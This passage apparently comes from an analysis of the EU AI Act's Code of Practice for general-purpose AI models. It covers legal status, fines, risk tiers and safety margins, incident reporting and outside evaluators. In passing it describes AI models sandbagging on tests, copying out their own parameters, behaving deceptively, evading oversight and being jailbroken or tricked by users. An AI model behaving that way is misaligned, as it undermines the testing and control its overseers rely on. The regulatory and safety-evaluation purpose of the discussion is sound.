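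The Act does not make clear whether providers can still rely on the Code when a standard covers only some of the duties. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow reliance on a code until "a harmonised standard is published". On a literal reading, a standard on documentation alone could end a provider's right to rely on the Copyright chapter. It would be more sensible for standards to replace the Code duty by duty, since a standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the duties it covers.

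### The adequacy assessment

A code must pass an official assessment before providers can rely on it. The Commission issued Opinion C(2025) 5361 on 1 August 2025, three weeks after the Code's publication and one day before the duties began. It concluded that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission cited the Code's clear objectives and practical tools, such as the standard documentation form and the appendices on types of risk.

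The Commission accepted that the Code had no performance indicators, which the chairs had dropped, but considered the reporting commitments adequate for the time being, especially those on systemic risk. That view is fairly generous, because there is no agreed standard for judging the reports.

The AI Board assessed the Code separately. Digital Policy Alert notes that the Commission's opinion referred to a forthcoming assessment by the Board, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* dates the endorsements by the Commission and the Board to 1 August. At the time, the Act required a finding by the AI Office and the Board, so the Commission's opinion alone would not have been enough.

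The assessment covers only the text of the Code, so it does not establish whether a particular signatory follows it. An opinion has no binding force under the EU treaties, and CADE reports that the Commission reserved the option to reassess the Code. The Commission also stressed that participation does not replace duties under other EU law, especially copyright law. A rightsholder who believes that a provider copied a book unlawfully can still sue, even if the provider has followed the Copyright chapter.

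### What the Digital Omnibus changed in Article 56(6)

| | Original Article 56(6) | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing whether a code covers the duties | AI Office and AI Board | Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Monitoring whether it achieves its objectives | AI Office and AI Board | Commission and AI Board |
| Publishing the assessment | AI Office and AI Board | Commission |
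| Giving a code "general validity" in the Union | Commission, by implementing act | No such power |

Replacing the AI Office with the Commission changes little, since the Office is legally part of the Commission. The Board lost more, because it used to share the decision on adequacy and now only advises on it. The Commission must take the Board's opinion seriously but may depart from it, so member states could no longer block a finding that a revised Code is adequate.

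The Commission could have given the Code general validity through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law, after a vote by a committee of member-state representatives. It never did so, and the power no longer exists. Latham & Watkins write that endorsement gave the Code general validity, but they confuse the adequacy assessment with the implementing act.

The Act did not define general validity, so what it would have achieved is debatable. The EU's data protection regulation uses the same phrase for codes of conduct, and those codes still bind only the companies that adhere to them. On that model, general validity would have confirmed the Code's status across the Union without forcing anyone to follow it. Nemitz and Oueslati evidently expected more from it, since they wanted the Commission to use the power against companies that refused to sign. The Parliament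 and Council justified the deletion on the grounds that the Code's limited legal effect made formal approval unnecessary.

They left a drafting problem behind. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, and so does the article on monitoring, but nobody can now approve one in the original sense. A very literal lawyer might argue that even full signatories must therefore demonstrate alternative means of compliance. The recital answers this by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". (It cites Article 54(2) where it must mean 55(2), so it has a slip of its own.)

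### What remains of the fallback in Article 56(9)

Article 56(9) allows the Commission to adopt common rules itself for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Unlike the Code, those rules would apply to every provider.

The drafters finished the Code before the deadline, so only a finding of inadequacy could now open this route. The better view is that such a finding could do so even after August 2025, although the sentence begins with that date and so arguably applies it to both conditions. Article 56(6) requires the Commission to keep monitoring whether the Code achieves its objectives, which would have little point if a bad result could have no consequence.

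A refusal to sign does not trigger the fallback, which limits its value as a legislative backstop. If half the providers rejected an adequate Code, the Commission could not impose common rules on them under this paragraph without first declaring inadequate a text that it had commissioned and endorsed. The pressure on those companies would come mainly from Articles 53 and 55.

A provider can also gain a presumption of conformity by complying with common specifications, as with harmonised standards. These specifications are technical requirements that the Commission sets by implementing act. According to its guidelines, the Commission may adopt them under Article 41 if it has requested harmonised standards and they are late or unsatisfactory.

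### What the Commission promises signatories

Most of the advantages of signing come from the Commission's statements about how it will use its powers. The Act guarantees little beyond the right to rely on the Code. The European Commission (2025) describes the following benefits in the guidelines and on a page for prospective signatories.

The Commission will focus its enforcement on whether a signatory adheres to the Code. The signatory's lawyers can therefore work from a known list of Measures instead of a few general sentences in the Act. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties that chapter covers.

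**Good faith in the first year.** Signatories had until 2 August 2026 to implement all their commitments. The page for signatories promises that the AI Office "will not necessarily" treat incomplete implementation as a breach, and gives the cybersecurity measures as an example of work that takes time. The European Commission's general questions and answers go further, promising that the AI Office would not reproach signatories that had not finished for violating the Act. The difference in wording could matter if a dispute over that year reached a court. Neither promise covers conduct since August 2026.

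The Commission warns that providers who do not sign the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. It does not offer signatories a fixed limit on such requests, and its powers to make them, under Articles 91 and 92, apply equally to signatories and non-signatories.

**Consideration of commitments when setting fines.** This benefit does have a basis in the Act, since Article 101 obliges the Commission to take account of commitments "made in relevant codes of practice" when it sets a fine. Under the guidelines' more cautious wording, the Commission "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor, and only if the provider has implemented them.

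Neither version guarantees a lower fine. Article 101 does not specify whether a commitment should lower or raise the fine, and a company that signed a precise commitment and then ignored it could hardly expect leniency for having signed. The Commission might even cite the signature as evidence that the company knew what to do. The guidelines therefore seem right to reserve the benefit for commitments that a provider has carried out.

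The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Act's general article on penalties caps fines for small companies at the lower of two amounts, but Article 101, which governs these fines, has no such rule. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million therefore faces the same €15 million maximum, though the duty to keep fines proportionate should prevent a fine that large in practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

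A provider may sign or withdraw at any time. When the text changes, the AI Office will invite signatories to sign the new version, but the Commission has not explained what happens to a signatory that stays with the old one. Providers without systemic-risk models may sign the Safety and Security chapter if they specify which models it will cover.

A downstream provider can complain to the AI Office about an infringement whether or not the model's developer has signed the Code.

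### What non-signatories must do

The Act does not define the "adequate means" by which a provider outside the Code must demonstrate compliance. In its guidelines the Commission expects such a provider to:

- report the measures it has taken to the AI Office;
- explain how those measures ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code;
- give more detailed information over the model's whole lifecycle, including about later modifications.

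Only the duty to demonstrate compliance comes directly from Articles 53(4) and 55(2). The rest is the Commission's interpretation of that duty, set out in guidelines that do not bind the Court of Justice. A provider could refuse to prepare a gap analysis and demonstrate compliance in another way, for example by pointing to technical standards, which the AI Office may take into account. The Commission could still demand the underlying information under Article 91 and fine the provider for withholding it.

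The gap analysis is the most important item because it makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. A gap does not in itself breach the Act, and a provider might reasonably explain that a different safeguard works as well or that a Measure requires more than the law does. But the provider has to give that explanation, and has to compare its practices with a document it may have refused to sign because it disagreed with the details. This is the strongest support for the companies' complaint that the Code is less voluntary than the Commission maintains. The Commission can fairly reply that it needs some point of comparison to judge what is adequate, and that the Code is the only detailed one it has.

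### One security failure at three companies

Three hypothetical providers each have a worldwide turnover of €2 billion and a new model with systemic risk. In October 2026, the AI Office learns that each stores its model's parameters, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model, on servers that hundreds of outside contractors can access. Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Code's version of that duty is Commitment 6 of the Safety and Security chapter.

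Company A signed the whole Code. The AI Office would compare the servers with the Measures under Commitment 6 and quickly find the discrepancy. A year earlier, the Office would have treated the failure as unfinished implementation and helped to correct it, but that period is over. Company A can't rely on the Code because it did not follow it, and even a harmonised standard would not have protected a company that did not follow the standard. Company A could still argue that its security was adequate under the Act for some other reason, but that would be hard to sustain after it had undertaken to do more.

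Company B signed only the Copyright chapter. For security it counts as a non-signatory, so it has to show that its own measures are adequate, and the Commission will expect it to compare them with Commitment 6. Its copyright commitments are unlikely to reduce a fine for poor security. If it had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, it would be in the same position as Company A on security but would not have the Code's benefits for copyright and documentation.

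Company C signed no part of the Code. Its legal position on the servers is the same as Company B's, but it must also justify its measures under every other duty and can expect more questions. Its one small advantage over Company A is that the Commission cannot point to a promise it broke.

All three face the same €60 million ceiling and the same procedure. The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue, in which a provider may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. If the dialogue fails, Article 93 lets the Commission ask providers to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it oddly omits Article 55, which contains the security duty. To request better security, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It could also restrict or withdraw the model, or fine the company for the breach.

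The Code would help Company A much more if the company had carried out every Measure under Commitment 6 and the Commission still thought the servers insecure. The Commission could find a breach directly and require better protection in future, whereas under a harmonised standard it would have to prove that the standard was deficient. A fine would be harder to impose, because the Commission would have to show intent or negligence in a company that had followed measures the Commission itself had judged adequate. The provider with the missing energy data has the same defence, so it would probably escape a fine, though it may have to produce the figure.

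## How the safety chapter makes providers judge risk

The first six of the ten Commitments in the Safety and Security chapter cover how a signatory decides whether a model is safe enough, and what it must do if the model is not. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) fixes the order of the steps and prohibits signatories from going ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but it lets each signatory define "unacceptable".

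### Writing the Framework

Under Commitment 1, a signatory begins with a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how it manages systemic risk across all its models. The company must include:

- the criteria by which it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, with reasons;
- the safeguards it will need at each level of risk;
- an estimate of when it will have a model riskier than any it has now, which may be a range of dates;
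- the points in a model's life at which it will run quick tests;
- whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to go ahead.

A provider must notify the Commission when a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must finalise its Framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then reviews the Framework at least once a year, checking whether it is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar policies, and that the Code adds specifics such as thresholds defined in advance.

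Companies run the quick tests throughout development and use. They must do the full assessment before placing the model on the market, and again if something undermines the earlier conclusion. The duty not to proceed also covers development and internal use, but companies don't have to do a full assessment at those stages unless the quick tests indicate a problem. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months while running only the quick tests.

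### Identifying risks and building scenarios

Commitment 2 combines an open search with a fixed list. In the search, the company looks for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It keeps those that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, meaning they are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affect the Union market and can spread at scale. An appendix lists possible sources of such risks: 14 capabilities (such as operating autonomously), 10 behavioural tendencies (such as making up facts) and 13 features of the model's setting (such as its access to tools).

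Whatever the search finds, the company must always assess four risks:

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials much easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | Humans becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities |
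| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes this list as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme risks and people who wanted equal attention for fundamental rights. The first group got most of what it wanted, since the list mentions rights only under harmful manipulation. Other risks to rights are covered only if providers identify them in the open search, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that this search may leave out many privacy and discrimination risks.

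For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. The Code doesn't specify how many scenarios to write or how detailed they must be. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes several. In one, a model helps attackers strike multiple electrical substations at once, causing power cuts of more than a week. A company that takes this scenario seriously has to test its model on the software that runs power grids, not just on general hacking questions.

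### Testing the model and estimating the risk

Commitment 3 requires the company to research each risk, test the model, work out how it could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. The research can include literature reviews, incident databases and interviews with experts. Monitoring after release adds evidence.

The chapter requires test results to be accurate in the test setting, hold outside it and be reproducible. Evaluators must bring out the model's full abilities (elicitation) by giving it suitable tools, computing time and extra training. At a minimum, they must get as much out of the model as a relevant attacker could, and test it with the kinds of tools customers are likely to connect to it. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. The chapter gives 20 business days as an adequate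 minimum for most evaluations.

The rules for the estimate are much looser. A company may give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, but it may also write "unlikely" and "high impact" in a matrix, or just "moderate", even after weeks of rigorous testing. This leniency is understandable, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes risk management for general-purpose AI as being at an early stage and warns that not every method will suit every developer. But the leniency makes two companies' estimates hard to compare.

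### Risk tiers, the safety margin and the decision

Under Commitment 4, the company compares its findings with the risk tiers in its Framework. A tier is a level of risk defined mainly by what a model can do. The company must use tiers for the four specified risks, but for other risks it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.

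In METR's template, a model reaches the cyber offence tier when it solves, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR chose this threshold in August 2025 and says the Code does not prescribe it. A company whose models have already passed it would need to add a higher tier. METR left the harmful manipulation tier blank for companies to fill in, although the Code requires a measurable one. That part of the draft may be unfinished, but persuasion is also difficult to express as a test score.

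The company must also apply a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and the safeguards may fail. The margin only has to be "appropriate", and the Code sets no formula or minimum size for it.

A model that reaches a tier may still be safe enough to release. The tier determines which safeguards the model needs, and the company then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with those safeguards in place. Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed only if all of these risks are acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

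### An invented example

The company and all the figures in this example are invented. Halden AI wants to release a new model in the EU. Under its Framework, a model reaches the cyber-offence tier when it can solve 50 of 100 offensive challenges, each of which would take an expert about eight hours. Halden's evaluators test a version without safeguards, and it solves 41.

| Step | Challenges solved |
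|---|---|
| Measured score | 41 |
| Margin for under-elicitation | +7 |
| Margin for improvements after release | +4 |
| Adjusted score | 52 |
| Threshold for the tier | 50 |

Outside testers with better tools got 5 and 7 more solutions out of Halden's last two models than its own staff had, and the Framework bases its margin for under-elicitation on the larger gap. The other 4 points allow for new tools that Halden expects over the next six months.

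At 52, Halden must treat the model as having reached the tier. Under Halden's Framework, the risk at this tier is acceptable only if the company checks the identity of anyone who wants advanced cyber functions and monitors use for signs of crime. So far, Halden has only trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The risk is therefore unacceptable under the company's criteria, and Measure 4.2 forbids the release.

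Halden adds both safeguards and repeats the assessment. This time, testers posing as unverified users try to get around the safeguards, and they solve 6 challenges. Halden adds 5 in case real attackers find better methods, and the total of 11 is below the limit of 15 that its Framework sets for such users. If the other risks and the overall risk are also acceptable, Halden may release the model.

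Halden chose almost every number in this calculation. With a margin of 3 for under-elicitation, the adjusted score would have been 48, and Halden could have released the model with refusal training alone, provided it did not expect the risk to become unacceptable soon. A competitor with a threshold of 60 could have done so even with the larger margin. Both companies would have to justify their figures to the AI Office, but the Code provides no figures to compare them with.

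### Safety and security mitigations

Under Commitment 5, safeguards against misuse of the model and harmful behaviour by it must be appropriate and robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The chapter lists eight types of safeguard, none of them compulsory, including filtering the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and giving access first to vetted users. A company must also consider how it distributes the model. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can retrain it to remove its refusals, so a safeguard that works on the company's own servers may be useless for a downloadable model.

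Commitment 6, on protecting the model from theft, is far more specific. The company states in a Security Goal which attackers it intends to keep out, and these must include at least insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. The glossary describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and substantial existing infrastructure for attacks. "Insiders" include AI models that might copy their own parameters to another computer. The minimum does not include hackers working for states, so a company has to plan for them only if it expects them.

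An appendix lists security measures such as multi-factor authentication, a register of every device that stores the model's parameters, 256-bit encryption and a review of access rights at least every six months. A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, and phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable. The drafters could be this precise probably because cybersecurity is a much older field than AI safety and has more settled practices.

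### Lighter duties for less capable models

According to Prović, about 33 models exceeded the Act's compute threshold by July 2025. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced models. The Code's safety chapter reduces the burden for these less advanced models in two ways.

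A model is exempt from the security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would have little reason to steal it. All the other Commitments still apply. The exemption is sensible, but the chapter does not explain how to compare capabilities, so it is unclear whether a model that is worse than the downloadable one on most tests but better at virology would qualify.

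The "similarly safe or safer" route works by comparison with a reference model that the company has good reason to consider safe. A new model qualifies with regard to a particular risk if:

1. the company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause that harm;
2. it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
3. there is no other known difference that would materially increase the risk.

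The company then needs no independent evaluation for that risk, and it may also be exempt from some reporting and publication requirements. It must still identify the risks and run its own tests. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

Any model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can be a reference model without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Some such rule was necessary, because otherwise there would have been no reference models at first. A greater concern is that small increases in capability could add up, because companies may disregard minor increases and a new model can itself become a reference model after a full assessment. However, the company must find the risk acceptable each time.

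### What the Code fixes and what the provider decides

| Step | Fixed by the Code | Decided by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The four specified risks | Which other risks are systemic |
| Scenarios | Needed for every identified risk | How many, and in how much detail |
| Evaluation | Standards of rigour and elicitation | Which tests to run |
| Estimation | Must cover probability and severity | Whether to use numbers or words |
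| Tiers | Measurable, with at least one not yet reached | Where each tier begins |
| Safety margin | The uncertainties to consider | Its size |
| Decision | No proceeding if risk is unacceptable | How much risk is acceptable |
| Safety mitigations | Must be robust enough against attack | Which ones to use |
| Security mitigations | Detailed objectives and measures | Alternatives that meet the same objectives |

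Providers' freedom in these choices depends on two terms defined in the glossary. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice". Best practice is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate the risks, so the companies' own practices set the baseline.

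Evaluation, risk modelling and estimation must be at least state of the art. Tiers, margins and safety mitigations need only be appropriate, though according to a recital, that will often mean state of the art too. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such wording invites divergent interpretations and complicates enforcement. Companies must explain their choices, and the AI Office can disagree. But the Office would have to argue that a margin of 3 points was inappropriate, which is harder than showing that a company had broken a rule requiring 7.

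### Whether existing tests are good enough

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether popular benchmarks measure what a signatory has to assess. They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and selected five benchmarks that these companies used, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions. Experts labelled 597 of them according to the Code's lists of capabilities and tendencies. The researchers then labelled the whole set with the language model that agreed best with the experts. Its agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

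The benchmarks mostly tested whether models make up facts or perform unreliably. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research. The researchers used their own judgement to group the questions under the four specified risks, because the Code does not link its lists to those risks.

| Specified risk | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capability |
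|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.7% | 17 on such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy |

The figure for manipulation is misleading because almost all the questions behind it were about factual errors and social bias. Only about 0.3% of all the questions tested manipulation, persuasion or deception directly.

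The gaps partly reflect which benchmarks the researchers chose. They left out the companies' confidential tests and SecureBio, a test of biological risk that their own review found OpenAI and Anthropic used. METR's template names public tests for all four risks, including RepliBench, which measures whether a model can replicate autonomously. The study therefore shows convincingly that a company can't rely on general knowledge tests, but it doesn't show that suitable tests are missing. Benchmarks alone would not satisfy the Code anyway, because evaluations must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

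More recent work suggests that how companies combine results may matter as much as coverage. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks into the four risks and tested 18 models. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted the worst case instead of the average. The Code does not specify which to use, so a company could keep a model below a tier by averaging. METR adds that there is no clear way to translate benchmark scores into real-world harm.

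### How the steps apply to AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and with little human supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues analysed how well the AI Act and the Code deal with such systems, and judged the chapter's assessment steps fairly favourably. The chapter lists autonomy, tool use and collusion between models among its sources of risk. Evaluators must also test a model with the tools that customers are likely to give it, so a company may have to observe it working as an agent on a long task, not just answering isolated questions.

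They are more critical of the safeguards. Filters and refusals work best when a user makes one obviously harmful request, but an agent can cause harm through a long series of steps that each look innocent. In their example, an attacker takes over an agent that gives financial or health advice. Each answer still seems helpful, but over time the agent steers the user by stressing some facts and leaving out others. Vetting users before granting access doesn't solve this, because the provider has little control over what customers build afterwards. The chapter mentions agent-specific safeguards, such as identification for agents and tools for monitoring incidents, only as options, and it doesn't require an emergency stop.

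This criticism is largely right, but part of it would apply to any regulation of models. The company that builds an agent decides which accounts and tools the agent can use, but the chapter applies only to the company that provides the model. The main illustration is also a weak test of the chapter. In it, customers tricked Anthropic's Claude model, which was running an office vending machine, in ways the researchers could not have anticipated. This shows how hard agents are to predict, but a vending machine that loses money is not a systemic risk. The example of the hijacked adviser is more worrying because the same method could work on millions of people.

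### Whether providers should set their own thresholds

The best argument for leaving thresholds to providers is that nobody knows the right ones yet. If the drafters had written an eight-hour cyber threshold into the Code in 2025, the AI Office might now be enforcing a limit that models had already passed or that had little to do with harm. The legislature left the detail to a code for much the same reason. Providers also know their models best, and the right safeguards depend on how a provider releases its model.

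A signatory may update its Framework whenever appropriate, and the chapter doesn't forbid raising a threshold just before a launch. The signatory must record how and why it made the change and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is therefore too optimistic when it says that defining tiers in advance also prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk shortly before a release. A late change would look suspicious, though, and that may be the main deterrent.

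CSET also presents the case against letting providers set their own risk thresholds. It cites assessments from before the Code took effect in which almost no leading developer had defined how much risk it would accept, and points out that commercial interests can easily conflict with caution. The company earns the revenue from a release, while most of the harm from a major cyberattack would fall on other people. A cautious company may also lose customers to a competitor that accepts more risk, so even well-meaning companies have a reason to set lenient thresholds.

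The arguments about uncertainty justify letting companies choose their tests and adjust their margins. They are a much weaker reason to let companies decide how much harm the public should tolerate, which is a political question. The AI Office could set that limit and leave the measurement to providers. The limit might resemble METR's example of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The Office might not have to rewrite the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with its guidance on the Act. But a company would then have to show from its test scores that the probability was no more than 10%, and no one can yet do that reliably.

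## What providers must report and whom they must let in

A signatory chooses most of the numbers in its risk assessment, so it matters who else can see them. Commitments 7 to 10 of the Safety and Security chapter require the company to report its assessment to the AI Office, while the public gets a summary at most. The chapter's separate rules on testing and monitoring give outside evaluators access to the model, though the company picks them.

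### The Model Report

Under Commitment 7, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. Its core is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. Halden AI, the invented company whose model reached the cyber-offence tier only because of an 11-point margin, would have to disclose and defend that margin.

The company must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Halden might write that its justification depends on criminals being unable to get past its identity checks. If criminals later get past them, Halden must update the report, and it can hardly call the event irrelevant after naming it in advance.

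According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the report also includes:

- how the company trained the model, how people use it and how it is supposed to behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything);
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and how the evaluators ran and scored the tests;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
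- the safeguards and their known limitations;
- a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, what new capabilities it expects and which safeguards it will add.

The random samples let the AI Office read what the model wrote instead of relying on a score, but five samples can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model behaves deceptively in 2% of test runs, five random samples will miss the behaviour about 90% of the time, and the Office would need about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. The company must also include any individual run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and the Office can ask for more samples, though it has to know when to ask.

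The company must also report developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient model design or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. These reports and the six-month plans give the regulator some early warning. The plans don't bind the company, because the chapter treats information about future business as subject to change.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security laws that apply to the company require them. This exception could matter most for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a government may have classified some of the relevant material.

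The Office does not have to approve the report. A company may deliver it on the day of release, so officials may start reading it after customers have begun using the model.

### One model's calendar

Suppose Halden notifies the Commission on 11 January 2027 of its first model with systemic risk and plans to release it on 1 March.

| Step | Deadline in the Code | Halden's date |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the Framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | 8 February 2027 |
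| Give the AI Office the Framework | Five business days after confirming it | 15 February 2027 |
| Deliver the Model Report | By release | 1 March 2027 |
| Deliver the full report if Halden uses the extension | Up to 15 business days later | 22 March 2027 |
| Update the Model Report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models | 1 September 2027 |
| Assess the Framework again | Every 12 months from release, or sooner if problems arise | 1 March 2028 |
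| Stop keeping the technical documentation | At least 10 years after release | 1 March 2037 |

Both conditions for the Framework apply, so the earlier date counts. If Halden had wanted to release the model on 15 February, it would have had to confirm the Framework by 1 February.

Halden can use the 15-day extension only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The report gives the reasons for release and any wider changes in risk, but it need not include the evaluation results or the samples. The Office could therefore have the company's conclusion for up to three weeks without most of the evidence.

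Halden can skip a six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if the current model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. Halden must update the report sooner if it plans a change that would materially undermine its justification, such as giving the model powerful new tools. It must then finish a new assessment and the updated report before customers get the change. For events outside its control, it only has to act within "a reasonable amount of time".

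### Reporting serious incidents

Under Commitment 9, the deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm. The deadlines apply if the model directly or indirectly led to the harm, or if the company suspects with reasonable likelihood that it did.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
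| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has longer to report a death than a data breach, probably because authorities can still contain a breach or a power failure if they hear about it quickly.

If Halden learns on 10 May 2027 that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's network, its first report is due by 15 May. The report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response, as far as Halden knows them. The analysis of root causes can come later. Halden must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records that the Commission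 issued a standard form for these reports on 4 November 2025.

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. A company that makes little effort to find incidents could report late without missing a deadline. To prevent this, the chapter requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, and to tell users and downstream companies how to report incidents. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

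A company does not have to file a separate incident report for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It may have to update the Model Report, but only if it concludes that the near miss materially undermined the case for release.

### Outside evaluators before release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who argue for third-party auditing because of the problems with voluntary self-governance. The AI Act recital reproduced by SpringLex (2024) calls for adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which allows a company to do all the testing itself. But under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, outside evaluation is the default for each systemic risk.

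The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets if they need access to them. In return, the company owes them adequate access, information, time and resources. Depending on the risk, this can include:

- the model's internal calculations and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering;
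- the version with the fewest safeguards;
- relevant training data and earlier test results;
- enough computing power and engineering support to repeat tests and fix errors.

The benchmark of 20 business days for most evaluations also applies to outside evaluators. The company may not store or analyse these evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular test.

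A company needs no outside evaluator if its model is similarly safe or safer, or if it cannot find anyone qualified. A company that cannot find an evaluator must have started searching early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must also explain in the Model Report why it found no one, and treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For Halden, that should mean a larger safety margin.

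Independence is harder to guarantee. The glossary requires that an evaluator have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but the company still chooses the evaluator and may pay it. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer presumably fails this test, but the Code sets no maximum share of income and no waiting period for former employees. By June 2026, companies had been relying on the Code for almost a year. That month, the AI Office sought experts for a July workshop on what independence and qualifications to require, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

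### Outside evaluators after release

Measure 3.5 requires companies to monitor how their models behave after release, for instance through user feedback, bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and logs that protect privacy. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office met with signatories in July 2026 and explained how analysis of real-world use can complement tests before release.

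The same Measure requires the company to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and to both versions' chains of thought where available. The company must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators. Models that are similarly safe or safer are exempt.

These evaluators have two protections that Appendix 3.5 does not give to those who test before release. The company may not retaliate against them by legal or technical means, such as a lawsuit or a blocked account, for their testing or for publishing their findings. It also cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days, about six weeks, from the day it learns of the findings. Evaluators lose the protection against retaliation if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger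 public safety, use their findings as threats or ignore the company's disclosure procedure.

The company may exceed the 30-day limit when a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the risk. A longer delay is reasonable for a working method of producing a pathogen, but the chapter names no one other than the company to decide what is exceptional. The protection also seems to cover only evaluators whom the company has admitted, so a researcher who finds a serious flaw through an ordinary paid account may not be protected.

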